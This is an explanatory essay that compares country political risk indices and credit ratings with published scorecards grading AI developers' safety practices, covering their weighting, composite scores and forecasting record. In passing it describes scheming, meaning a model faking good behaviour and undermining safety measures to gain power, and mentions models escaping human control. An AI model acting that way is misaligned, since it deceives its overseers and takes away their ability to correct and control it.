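# What the track record of political risk indices implies for AI safety scorecards

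## Who rates countries and AI developers, and what they measure

A country risk rating is a score or letter grade for the risk of losing money by lending to a country, investing in it or trading with it. Banks and companies have bought such ratings for more than forty years, long enough for economists to compare old scores with the defaults, coups and seizures of property that followed. Since 2023, a few universities, non-profits and individuals have published ratings of a similar form for AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these grade how carefully a company handles the risks of its models. The AI ratings have a short record, so the longer record of country ratings is a natural place to look for what such ratings can do and how they go wrong.

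Raters of countries and raters of AI developers both start by collecting indicators about the country or company they are assessing. An indicator is a single observable item, such as a law, a debt ratio, a published policy, or a test result. Most raters then combine their indicators into a composite score, a single number or letter, which is usually the part that reaches newspapers and investment committees.

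### Ratings of countries

Political risk is the chance that political events harm investors in a country. A new government might take over a foreign-owned mine, forbid companies to send their profits abroad, or lose control of the province where a factory stands. A political risk index is a composite score for that chance, though raters define political risk differently. The finance magazine Euromoney has long ranked countries, and its *Country Risk* defined political risk by its effect on the creditor, as the risk that payments for goods, loans or dividends fail to arrive or that capital cannot leave the country.

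According to PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology*, the editors of a financial newsletter created the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) in 1980 for clients with business abroad. PRS Group, an American forecasting firm, took it over in 1992 and rates 140 countries every month. The guide's political rating is meant to compare countries' political stability and has twelve components. One of them, the "investment profile", covers expropriation, blocked profits and late payment, which harm investors directly. Most of the others cover conditions that might lead to such harm, such as corruption, ethnic tensions, unemployment or military involvement in politics. The rating therefore combines a measure of harm to investors with assumptions about what causes it. PRS Group's staff assign the political scores using their own judgement and a fixed list of questions for each component.

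Two other often-cited raters are the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Environment Risk Intelligence (BERI). The Economist Intelligence Unit, a sister business of *The Economist*, sells one service on credit, government debt and banking risk and another on the threats that politics, crime and poor infrastructure pose to a company's operations. BERI, one of the oldest firms in the field, builds its index from the scores of a panel of experts. *Country Risk Indices* (Rao, 2012) catalogued dozens more raters for the British government's aid department and found no generally accepted method among them. Their indices were also hard to compare because most raters sell their product and keep the details of their methods private.

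A sovereign credit rating is narrower. It is a letter grade for the chance that a government defaults on its debt, either by missing a payment of interest or principal or by making its lenders accept worse terms than it had promised them. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard and Poor's and Fitch, dominate this business. Standard and Poor's grades run from AAA down to D. According to Rao, the agency assesses a country's political institutions, economy, position towards foreign creditors, public finances and monetary policy. The magazine *Institutional Investor* instead surveyed leading international bankers. It asked them to rate each country's creditworthiness from zero to 100 and averaged their answers, giving more weight to bankers with more exposure around the world.

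Credit raters consider politics because a government that has the money to repay its debts may still choose not to. *Political Risk, Economic Risk and Financial Risk* (Erb, Harvey and Viskanta, 1996) reports that ICRG and many other raters use economic and financial indicators as measures of a country's ability to pay, and political indicators as measures of its willingness.

The World Bank produced a third kind of country rating. From 2003 until the Bank dropped it in 2021, *Doing Business* ranked economies (190 of them in its last years) by the regulations a local company faced when it started up, registered property, paid taxes or took a customer to court. Bank staff asked lawyers, accountants and officials how the rules would treat a standardised, hypothetical firm. A good rank meant that the rules were convenient, and was not a forecast that investors would keep their money.

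PRS Group lists institutional investors, banks, multinational companies, exporters, currency traders and shipping firms among ICRG's users. These users want to know where to invest, what interest to charge and how much insurance to buy. Researchers and official bodies also use the scores, often for purposes the raters did not have in mind. The endorsements on PRS Group's website include a quote from a 2019 International Monetary Fund working paper in which economists chose ICRG as a stand-in for the quality of a country's institutions because it covered more countries and years than the alternatives. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, another set of country scores, draw on 31 sources, and Rao finds that these include ICRG and products of the Economist Intelligence Unit.

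Only the political risk indices measure political risk in the strict sense, but the evidence on credit ratings and *Doing Business* is also worth examining, partly because the products overlap. Standard and Poor's includes a political score in its credit rating, and Euromoney included credit ratings in a later version of its country score. The products also rank countries in much the same order. Erb and colleagues compared the ratings of October 1995 and found a rank correlation of 95% between the bankers' survey and the grades of Moody's and Standard and Poor's, where 100% would mean an identical order. ICRG's financial rating reached 90%. Its other ratings, including the political one, agreed less closely with the agencies, and the correlation between its economic rating and Moody's grades was 68%.

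The raters largely agreed that Switzerland was safer than Argentina, but they agreed much less about when either was getting better or worse. When Erb and colleagues looked at how the scores moved together over time, the average correlation across countries was 26% between ICRG's financial rating and the bankers' survey, and at most 35% between any two of ICRG's three component ratings. A finding about credit ratings therefore doesn't necessarily apply to political risk indices, especially if it concerns timing.

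Credit ratings are unusually easy to check because defaults are public events with dates. Researchers can run an outcome test, a comparison of earlier scores with the harmful events that followed, without first arguing about what counts as an event, which is harder to settle for political harm. *Doing Business* is relevant for a different reason. It graded rules as experts described them, and of all the country ratings it is the closest to what most AI scorecards do.

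### Scorecards for AI developers

A scorecard is an outside rater's published comparison of AI developers' safety practices. Much of what raters compare is in documents, the most important of which is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The non-profit evaluator METR proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, and according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first one went into trial use that September. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

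*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a good framework should contain. Mainly, the developer should commit to having protections of a specified strength in place by the time tests show that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous capability, and to pausing if it cannot provide them. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a framework of some kind, and some of these now carry legal weight. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to submit theirs to the EU's AI Office.

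The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the scorecards. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dates its first edition to November 2024 and has published three more, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The number of companies covered has grown from six to nine. A panel of seven outside experts grades each company in six areas, including the tests it runs on its models and its protection of whistleblowers. At the launch of the *AI Safety Index* (2024), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said its purpose was to show the public "where these AI labs stand on safety issues".

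AI Lab Watch covered similar topics with far fewer resources. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) presented it in April 2024 as an unfunded, one-person project, and described listing actions that AI developers should take and then checking who was taking them. Stein-Perlman later announced a rewritten version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, but admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and called the scorecard mostly "a collection of information". By September 2025 the project had stopped. Stein-Perlman wrote on the home page that nobody was maintaining the site, though it might resume or pass to someone else.

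SaferAI, a research non-profit, concentrates on how developers manage risk. Its first ratings, published in October 2024, placed six companies on a scale from zero to five (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). SaferAI's Siméon Campos told TIME that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments. SaferAI last updated them in July 2026. It also produced the study by Stelling and colleagues, which assesses the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries that have managed danger for longer, such as aviation and nuclear power.

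The remaining two raters are academic and cover narrower subjects. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to let outsiders test their models for faults and to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024.

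The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores AI developers on what they disclose. It has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Its indicators include the sources of training data, energy use and the effects of a model after release. Developers earn credit for disclosing a fact even if it isn't reassuring, so a high score shows that a company is open but not necessarily that it is careful.

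All five of these rate companies, while other indices rate the models. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a ranking of models in December 2026 by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Scorecards and audits

Auditors have more access to a company than scorecard makers, who rely mostly on public information. An auditor reads internal records, questions staff, may test systems that the public never sees, and checks the company's claims against the findings.

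The Future of Life Institute also uses press investigations, results from independent tests of the models, and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered for the 2026 edition. But it concedes that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

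Wang and colleagues were stricter about evidence. They used only what the companies had published and entered a zero where they found no adequate document. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies received zero for the whole commitment. Some of the 11 may have had poor security, and others may have had good security but sensible reasons not to describe it to potential thieves. Both would receive the same score, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof. SaferAI's study can err in the other direction and rate a company too highly, because it scores what a framework commits the company to do, and the company may not follow even an excellent commitment.

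A reader of Stein-Perlman's announcement asked what a score of 100%, 50%, or 37% was supposed to mean, and the same could fairly be asked of any of these scorecards. A sovereign credit rating refers to a possible default, which anyone can eventually check, whereas a C+ for safety practices refers to the practices themselves. Most of the raters have aims that don't require the grades to forecast anything. Stelling and colleagues name several: to prove that a measure is feasible by pointing to a competitor that has adopted it, to put a company's reputation at stake, and to help regulators find gaps.

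An insurer, a regulator or a large customer may want to know which developer is more likely to cause serious harm next year, and will be tempted to treat the grades as an answer. The grades can predict harm only if the documents they are based on match what the companies do, and if companies with better practices, as the raters measure them, cause less harm. Better practices need not be the cause of the lower harm, as long as the two are correlated. Without that correlation, a scorecard may describe a company accurately and still be useless as a forecast.

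## How indicators become a single score

To turn a list of indicators into one number, a rater scores each indicator on a scale, gives it a weight, and combines the results, usually by adding or averaging. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the scales and weights. Different weights can change a country's rating from risky to safe even when nothing in the country has changed.

### The formula of the International Country Risk Guide

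PRS Group builds ICRG's composite score from 22 components, and on each of them more points mean less risk. The twelve political components add up to at most 100 points, the five financial ones to 50 and the five economic ones to 50. The composite is half of the total:

composite = (political + financial + economic) / 2

PRS Group's composite risk rating runs from 0 to 100, and the political rating makes up half of it. The company classes a composite score of 80 or more as very low risk, 70 to 79.9 as low, 60 to 69.9 as moderate, 50 to 59.9 as high, and anything below 50 as very high. The same bands apply to the political rating.

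An invented country shows how this works. Suppose that it exports oil, has healthy finances, and has a government that treats foreign companies badly. An analyst might score its politics like this:

| Political component | Maximum points | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Government stability | 12 | 7 |
| Socioeconomic conditions | 12 | 6 |
| Investment profile | 12 | 4 |
| Internal conflict | 12 | 7 |
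| External conflict | 12 | 8 |
| Corruption | 6 | 2 |
| Military in politics | 6 | 2 |
| Religious tensions | 6 | 4 |
| Law and order | 6 | 3 |
| Ethnic tensions | 6 | 3 |
| Democratic accountability | 6 | 2 |
| Bureaucracy quality | 4 | 2 |
| **Political rating** | **100** | **50** |

For the other two ratings, PRS Group's staff look up each figure on a fixed scale. The current account, which appears twice, is roughly what a country earns from abroad minus what it pays abroad.

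| Financial and economic components | Maximum points | Figure | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt, % of GDP | 10 | 22% | 8.0 |
| Payments on foreign debt, % of exports | 10 | 7% | 9.5 |
| Current account, % of exports | 15 | +21% | 14.5 |
| Reserves, in months of imports | 5 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Change in exchange rate over a year | 10 | −2% | 10.0 |
| **Financial rating** | **50** | | **46.0** |
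| GDP per head, % of average | 5 | 120% | 3.5 |
| Growth of GDP | 10 | 4.5% | 9.0 |
| Inflation | 10 | 5% | 8.5 |
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 10 | +1.5% | 8.5 |
| Current account, % of GDP | 15 | +8.5% | 14.5 |
| **Economic rating** | **50** | | **44.0** |

The composite is (50 + 46 + 44) / 2 = 70, which is low risk. Yet the political rating is at the very bottom of the high-risk band, and the investment profile, with a third of its possible points, counts as very high risk. Strength in one area has made up for weakness in another, which is called compensation. It happens whenever a rater adds or averages scores, and PRS Group tells its users that it will. Compensation may be reasonable for a bondholder, since a government with large reserves can at least afford to pay. But those reserves do little to help the owner of a mine that the government is about to seize.

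A component's maximum points determine its weight, and some of the weights are surprising. Contract viability and expropriation share a single subcomponent of the investment profile, worth up to four points, or two in the composite after the halving. The two current account measures together are worth up to 15 points of the composite, more than seven times as much.

Euromoney's *Country Risk Methodology* gave political risk a weight of 25%, half its weight in ICRG, and divided the rest among eight categories such as economic performance, debt and access to bank loans. If political risk had a weight of 25% and the financial and economic ratings shared the other 75%, the invented country's score would rise from 70 to 80, and it would count as very low risk. PRS Group itself suggests that users might adjust its weights. A travel company, for example, might double the points for religious and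 ethnic tensions and cut those for the investment profile.

The political half of the composite depends on the judgement of PRS Group's staff. If a more pessimistic analyst took one point off each of the five largest political components, the invented country would drop to 67.5, which is moderate risk. The fixed questions should make analysts more consistent, but the scales also reflect theories about politics that a client may not share. PRS Group accepts that a military regime can reduce business risks in the short term, but its military component still treats full military rule as the greatest risk because the firm expects corruption and armed opposition to follow. A company with a two-year contract could reasonably take the opposite view.

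The components have also changed over the years. When Erb and colleagues described ICRG in 1996, it used the same formula but had thirteen political and six economic factors, and its financial rating mixed data with opinion. In their data, Argentina's composite score rose from 40.0 (very high risk) at the start of 1984 to 71.5 (low risk) in July 1995. The two totals alone don't show how much of that rise came from political factors and how much from economic and financial ones.

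### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Euromoney later let its experts add factors of their own and ignore those they thought irrelevant. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers similar freedom. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 and sorted it into six domains. They sent the evidence to seven reviewers, who each graded the domains they knew about. A reviewer gave each company one letter for a whole domain and could weigh the indicators in it however they liked. The institute turned the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, B 3.0, C 2.0, D 1.0 and F zero, with about 0.3 more for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus) and then averaged twice:

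domain score = average of the reviewers' grades

overall score = average of the six domain scores

The institute publishes the domain grades as letters and keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. The last column below is a separate calculation, the unweighted average of each company's six published letter grades.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published score | Average of letters |
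|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) | 0.45 |
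| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) | 0.12 |

The lowest grades are for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute writes that no company scored above a C-, but the best grade in its tables is a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

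Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The most likely reason is that the institute rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter grade. Rounding down would explain why all nine published scores are higher than the averages of the letter grades, and why 2.66 appears as a C+ when a B- is worth 2.7.

High grades offset low ones here, as they did for the oil exporter. Anthropic's best domain is information sharing (B+), which includes publishing the instructions given to its models, signing voluntary codes, and answering the institute's own survey. Its worst is existential safety (D+). The two grades average to a C+, the same result as a C+ in both domains.

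Averaging grades treats every step on the scale as the same amount of safety, which may be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a C+ in a domain means a 3% chance of a serious failure there, and that the chance triples with each whole grade down. A company with a C+ in two domains then has about a 6% chance of at least one failure. A company with a B+ in one and a D+ in the other has the same average, but its chances are 1% and 9%, or about 10% together. Nobody knows how grades relate to failures, but if the relation is anything like this one, an average makes uneven companies look safer than they are.

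The institute could have used each company's worst domain as its overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have tied on a D+, Google DeepMind would have received a D, and the other six would have failed. This method prevents strong domains from offsetting weak ones, but it also hides differences among the failing companies. Meta, with a C- for its safety framework and a D+ in three other domains, would have received the same grade as Mistral, which failed five of the six domains.

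The domain weights hardly affect the order at the top of the table. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade was at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's was at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's was higher than Meta's. No set of weights can reverse that order if the letter grades are used. Before rounding, however, the institute scored OpenAI slightly above Anthropic in risk assessment, so a rater who gave that domain almost all the weight could rank OpenAI first.

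Dropping a single domain would change the order lower in the ranking. xAI failed on current harms, where reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. Without that domain, xAI's grades would average 0.54, ahead of Alibaba Cloud's 0.48 and Z.ai's 0.34, and it would move from seventh place to fifth.

The second decimal place means very little. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, although its published letter grades are no better in any domain and are worse in governance. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered a company's grade by one step (0.3), the company's overall score would fall by 0.01. OpenAI's 2.28 is close to the boundary between C and C+. The institute's table lists it as a C, down from a C+ in December 2025, but the report's text calls it a C+.

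Because reviewers choose the weights, they can mark a company down for punishing dissent even when its written whistleblowing policy looks good, as they did with Meta, which a fixed formula can't do. But they can also weigh the same indicator differently for different companies. Military use was a new indicator in 2026, and although most of the nine companies had defence work or faced allegations of military ties, reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. For the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there either.

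The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. Because it keeps the individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who all thought a company mediocre or from a split between Bs and Ds. They also can't tell how much of a change in grades since the last edition came from the companies rather than from the two new indicators and the new panel member.

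### Scores built from many small criteria

SaferAI's study of safety frameworks gives scorers less discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 25% if the framework addresses it partially, and 50% if the framework addresses it moderately. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

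The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (such as security and safeguards), and governance. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was. For a few criteria, they took the higher of two scores instead of the average, because a company could reach the same goal in either of two ways, such as testing a model thoroughly itself or paying outsiders to do it.

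Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from older industries, which have had decades to develop their methods. To see what was already feasible, Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

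Companies had the most to gain from copying one another in governance. Their best practices combined would score 75% there, against a median of 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 28%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second, but that order depends on the weights. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scored higher on treating them and on governance, where it led by 49% to 35%. Governance counts for 25% of the total, and OpenAI would come first if that weight were below about 19%.

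The overall score also depends on small judgements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives the weights for one of the four dimensions, along with an earlier round of scores. Anthropic received 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for explaining which risks it had left out, an average of 30%. This average makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total. The first criterion therefore carries 5% of the total weight (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25), and raising its score one step, from 50% to 75%, would add 1.25 points to Anthropic's overall score. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, so a step of that size is probably worth more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the later study. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

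The same weights limit how much a company can lose by neglecting something important. Searching for risks that nobody has yet identified counts for a fifth of the risk identification score, or 5% of the total. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on it, but none lost more than five points overall for this.

AI Lab Watch (2025) is a simpler case, because anyone could check the whole sum on its front page. Stein-Perlman scored seven categories and weighted them by their importance for safety and by how much the evidence revealed. In July 2025 Anthropic led with 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. This is how Anthropic's score came about:

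| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **27.5** |

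Anthropic earned more than three-quarters of its points by testing models and doing safety research. It earned only 2.4 points in scheming, misuse and security, the three categories closest to actual protection, although they carried 45% of the weight. Scheming means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Google DeepMind scored higher on scheming and security but finished six points behind Anthropic. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

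A rater's choice of evidence can affect scores more than any weight. Google DeepMind scored four times as much as Meta on AI Lab Watch, but slightly less than Meta in SaferAI's study by Stelling and colleagues. AI Lab Watch gave credit for research and for tests that a company had run. SaferAI's study considered only the text of the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework committed the company to more on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's contained more hedged language.

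### The case for a single score

Because the totals involve so much judgement, a rater could publish the parts without adding them up. One reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked for this, calling it silly to base a score on guesswork. Earlier in the discussion, Stein-Perlman had defended the numbers, saying they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing. A designer of the site thought the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

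Country ratings provide better evidence for using a composite rating. Erb and colleagues tested whether investors could have profited from changes in ICRG's ratings. Every six months, their hypothetical investor bought the stock markets of countries whose most recent rating change was an upgrade and sold those whose most recent change was a downgrade. Across all countries, after adjustment for risk, this strategy earned 10.7% a year with the composite rating and 7.6% with the economic rating, but lost 0.8% with the political rating. In emerging markets, the composite rating barely beat the economic rating, earning 8.4% compared with 8.2%. A different test related returns to the level of the ratings instead of changes in them. In that test, the financial rating did best and the composite rating came second.

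*Political Risk Spreads* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2014) tests ICRG's political rating more directly than share prices can. It compares the rating with later news of events such as wars and currency controls, and with the extra interest that governments pay on dollar bonds compared with the United States. On average, the rating predicted the events, and about a third of the extra interest reflected political risk. The sum of the twelve political components is therefore informative. But these results don't show that the sum predicts better than a few well-chosen components would, or that politics and finance belong in a single score like the one in which the invented oil exporter gained its 20 points.

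A total score can be more accurate than the indicators behind it because their errors can cancel. If an analyst rates a country a little too harshly on corruption and a little too generously on law and order, the total may be about right. When errors are independent and of similar size, the average of four scores typically has half the error of a single score. The gain is smaller when the errors share a source, as they may when seven reviewers all read the same grading sheets.

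The components also have to measure related things. Corruption, weak courts and a poor bureaucracy often go together, so each score is partly a check on the others. Disclosure and security at an AI company are less closely linked. A developer can publish a lot about its models and still protect their weights badly, so a good disclosure grade does not help correct a mistake in the security grade.

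## How often country ratings warned of crises

A composite score can look sensible and still be useless as a warning. Economists have tested country ratings against actual outcomes since at least the 1990s, and their results seem to conflict. The ratings did no better than chance in some tests and very well in others. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers counted as an alarm and as a crisis.

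### Scoring a warning

To score a rating as a warning, a researcher divides each country's history into periods, such as months or half-years, and decides which movements of the rating count as an alarm. A common choice is any downgrade. Each period then belongs in one of four boxes. Reinhart (2002), in *Default, Currency Crises and Sovereign Credit Ratings*, labels the boxes A to D and allows 24 months for the crisis to arrive:

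| | A crisis follows within 24 months | No crisis follows within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| **No alarm** | C (miss) | D (calm, and no alarm) |

The hit rate, A / (A + C), is the share of pre-crisis periods with an alarm. The false alarm rate, B / (B + D), is the share of calm periods with an alarm. The noise-to-signal ratio compares the two:

noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / hit rate

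A perfect alarm has a ratio of zero. At 1, the alarm goes off as often in calm times as before a crisis, so an investor learns nothing from it. Above 1, the alarm is misleading, because a crisis is less likely after an alarm than when there has been none.

How worried an investor should be after an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all periods that precede a crisis. If p is the base rate and r is the noise-to-signal ratio, then:

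chance of a crisis after an alarm = p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 periods precede a crisis, a base rate of 5%, and that two alarms each catch 20 of the 50. One alarm has a ratio of 1.05 and the other has a ratio of 0.45.

| | Ratio of 1.05 | Ratio of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 pre-crisis periods | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 950 calm periods | 399 | 171 |
| Chance of a crisis after an alarm | 20 / 419 = 4.8% | 20 / 191 = 10.5% |

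If the ratio is 1.05, the chance of a crisis after an alarm is slightly below the investor's starting estimate of 5%. A ratio of 0.45 doubles the chance, but about nine in ten alarms are still false. Because crises are rare, the ratio would have to be about 0.05 for half of the alarms to be right, meaning that the alarm would have to go off 19 times as often before a crisis as in calm times.

Some false alarms may be warnings that worked. If a government responds to a downgrade by cutting its deficit and so avoids a crisis, the researcher still has to count that period in box B. Nobody knows how often this happens, but such cases make raters look somewhat worse than they are.

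### Currency and banking crises

Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Rating the Rating Agencies*, applied this method to *Institutional Investor*'s survey of bankers. They had two ratings a year for 20 countries, including Argentina, Thailand and Sweden, from 1979 to 1995. The countries had 50 currency crises and 22 banking crises in that period. To date the currency crises, the researchers built an index that rises when a currency loses value or the central bank loses reserves, and counted a crisis whenever the index was at least three standard deviations above its average.

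They compared the bankers' ratings with the economic indicators with the best records. Some of these indicators were monthly, such as share prices and the inflation-adjusted exchange rate, and others were annual. The last column below is a separate calculation using the formula above with a base rate of 5%.

| | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of crises called | Chance of a crisis after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
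| **Currency crises** | | | |
| Bankers' ratings | 1.05 | 31% | 4.8% |
| Five best monthly indicators (average) | 0.45 | 70% | 10.5% |
| Three best annual indicators (average) | 0.49 | 36% | 9.7% |
| **Banking crises** | | | |
| Bankers' ratings | 1.62 | 22% | 3.1% |
| Five best monthly indicators (average) | 0.50 | 72% | 9.5% |
| Three best annual indicators (average) | 0.41 | 44% | 11.4% |

The bankers' ratings missed more than two-thirds of the currency crises and more than three-quarters of the banking crises, and they also gave many false alarms. Reinhart and colleagues thought the ratings compared badly with even the worst indicators. For banking crises, the terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to its imports) were almost as noisy as the bankers' ratings, but they signaled 92% of the crises. A lender who reacted to every alarm would therefore have missed very few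 banking crises, though much of the effort would have been wasted.

Reinhart and colleagues also report that an alarm from the bankers' ratings raised the probability of a currency crisis by 5.4 percentage points and of a banking crisis by 0.9. These gains are inconsistent with the study's ratios above 1, at which an alarm always lowers the probability. If 17% of periods preceded a currency crisis, as in Reinhart's later and larger sample, a gain of 5.4 points would need a ratio of about 0.7. The bankers' ratings would still be well behind the best indicators, but it is unclear whether they were worthless before currency crises or just weak.

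The comparison is also a little unfair to the bankers. The best indicators were chosen for the table because they performed well on past crises, and indicators chosen with hindsight usually do worse on new ones. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) offers stronger evidence because it assessed four statistical models of currency crises that staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had followed in practice since 1999. Only one, a long-horizon model, clearly beat guesswork, agency ratings and the crisis scores of private analysts. The evidence on another long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

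Reinhart and colleagues also estimated how much a change in a rating over the previous 12 months altered the probability of a crisis. They found no significant effect for the bankers' ratings. Changes in Moody's grades had no significant effect on the probability of a banking crisis, although the sample contained only seven banking crises. The effect was significant for currency crises, but a one-step downgrade raised their probability by only about one percentage point. When Reinhart repeated the test on 48 countries, that effect was not significant.

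Two studies of other raters were no more encouraging. In *Country risk measures*, Oetzel, Bettis and Zenner (2001) checked 11 widely used measures of country risk against periods of intense instability, identified by currency swings, in 17 countries over 19 years. The measures were very poor at predicting this instability. In *Country risk index and sovereign ratings*, San-Martín-Albizuri and Rodríguez-Castellanos tested Euromoney's country risk index, and the part of it that combines the grades of the three big agencies, against the external financial crises of 1992 to 2011, a period that includes the crash of 2008. Neither gave useful warning over the medium term.

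However, currency movements are a questionable test of political risk. A currency can fall because oil prices drop, without harming a foreign company's factory, and a government can seize the factory while the exchange rate hardly moves. A rater who forecast seizures well could therefore do badly in the study by Oetzel and colleagues.

Credit raters have a similar defence, since they promise an opinion about default, not about currencies or banks. The Nordic countries had currency and banking crises in the 1990s, and nobody expected their governments to default. In developing countries, though, a currency crisis often comes shortly before a default, so if the defence were right, the ratings should have done better there. Reinhart and colleagues tested this by dropping the rich countries from their sample, and the results hardly changed.

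Financial markets gave little warning of the crises either. Reinhart and colleagues point out that the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates was a poor predictor, as were published exchange-rate forecasts. Like the raters, almost everyone else predicted crises badly, apart from a few economists with the right indicators.

### Defaults

Default is the natural test of a credit rating. Reinhart's study tests the same rating changes against both currency crises and defaults. It covers 62 countries for the bankers' survey, 48 for Moody's and 46 for Standard and Poor's. This table shows the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the measured one if the ratings had no connection with the crises. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

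| Rater | Currency crises | Defaults | Defaults, including those that rescues averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' survey | 7% | 6% | 14% |
| Moody's | 41% | 5% | 10% |
| Standard and Poor's | 77% | 5% | 12% |

Reinhart concluded that ratings do "considerably better" at predicting defaults than currency crises. The difference is large for the two agencies but very small for the bankers, whose result for currency crises disappeared when Reinhart used other time lags. Even for defaults, changes in ratings explained very little. All three raters scored about 0.01 on a measure of fit where zero means no help and one means perfect prediction.

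The last column includes governments that avoided default only with enormous loans from abroad. Reinhart had little doubt that Mexico, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey would have defaulted without them. The ratings' record looks worse when such cases are included. A rater who foresaw the rescue might reasonably have left the grade unchanged, but a lender who wanted to know whether the country was heading for serious trouble would have learned little from that grade.

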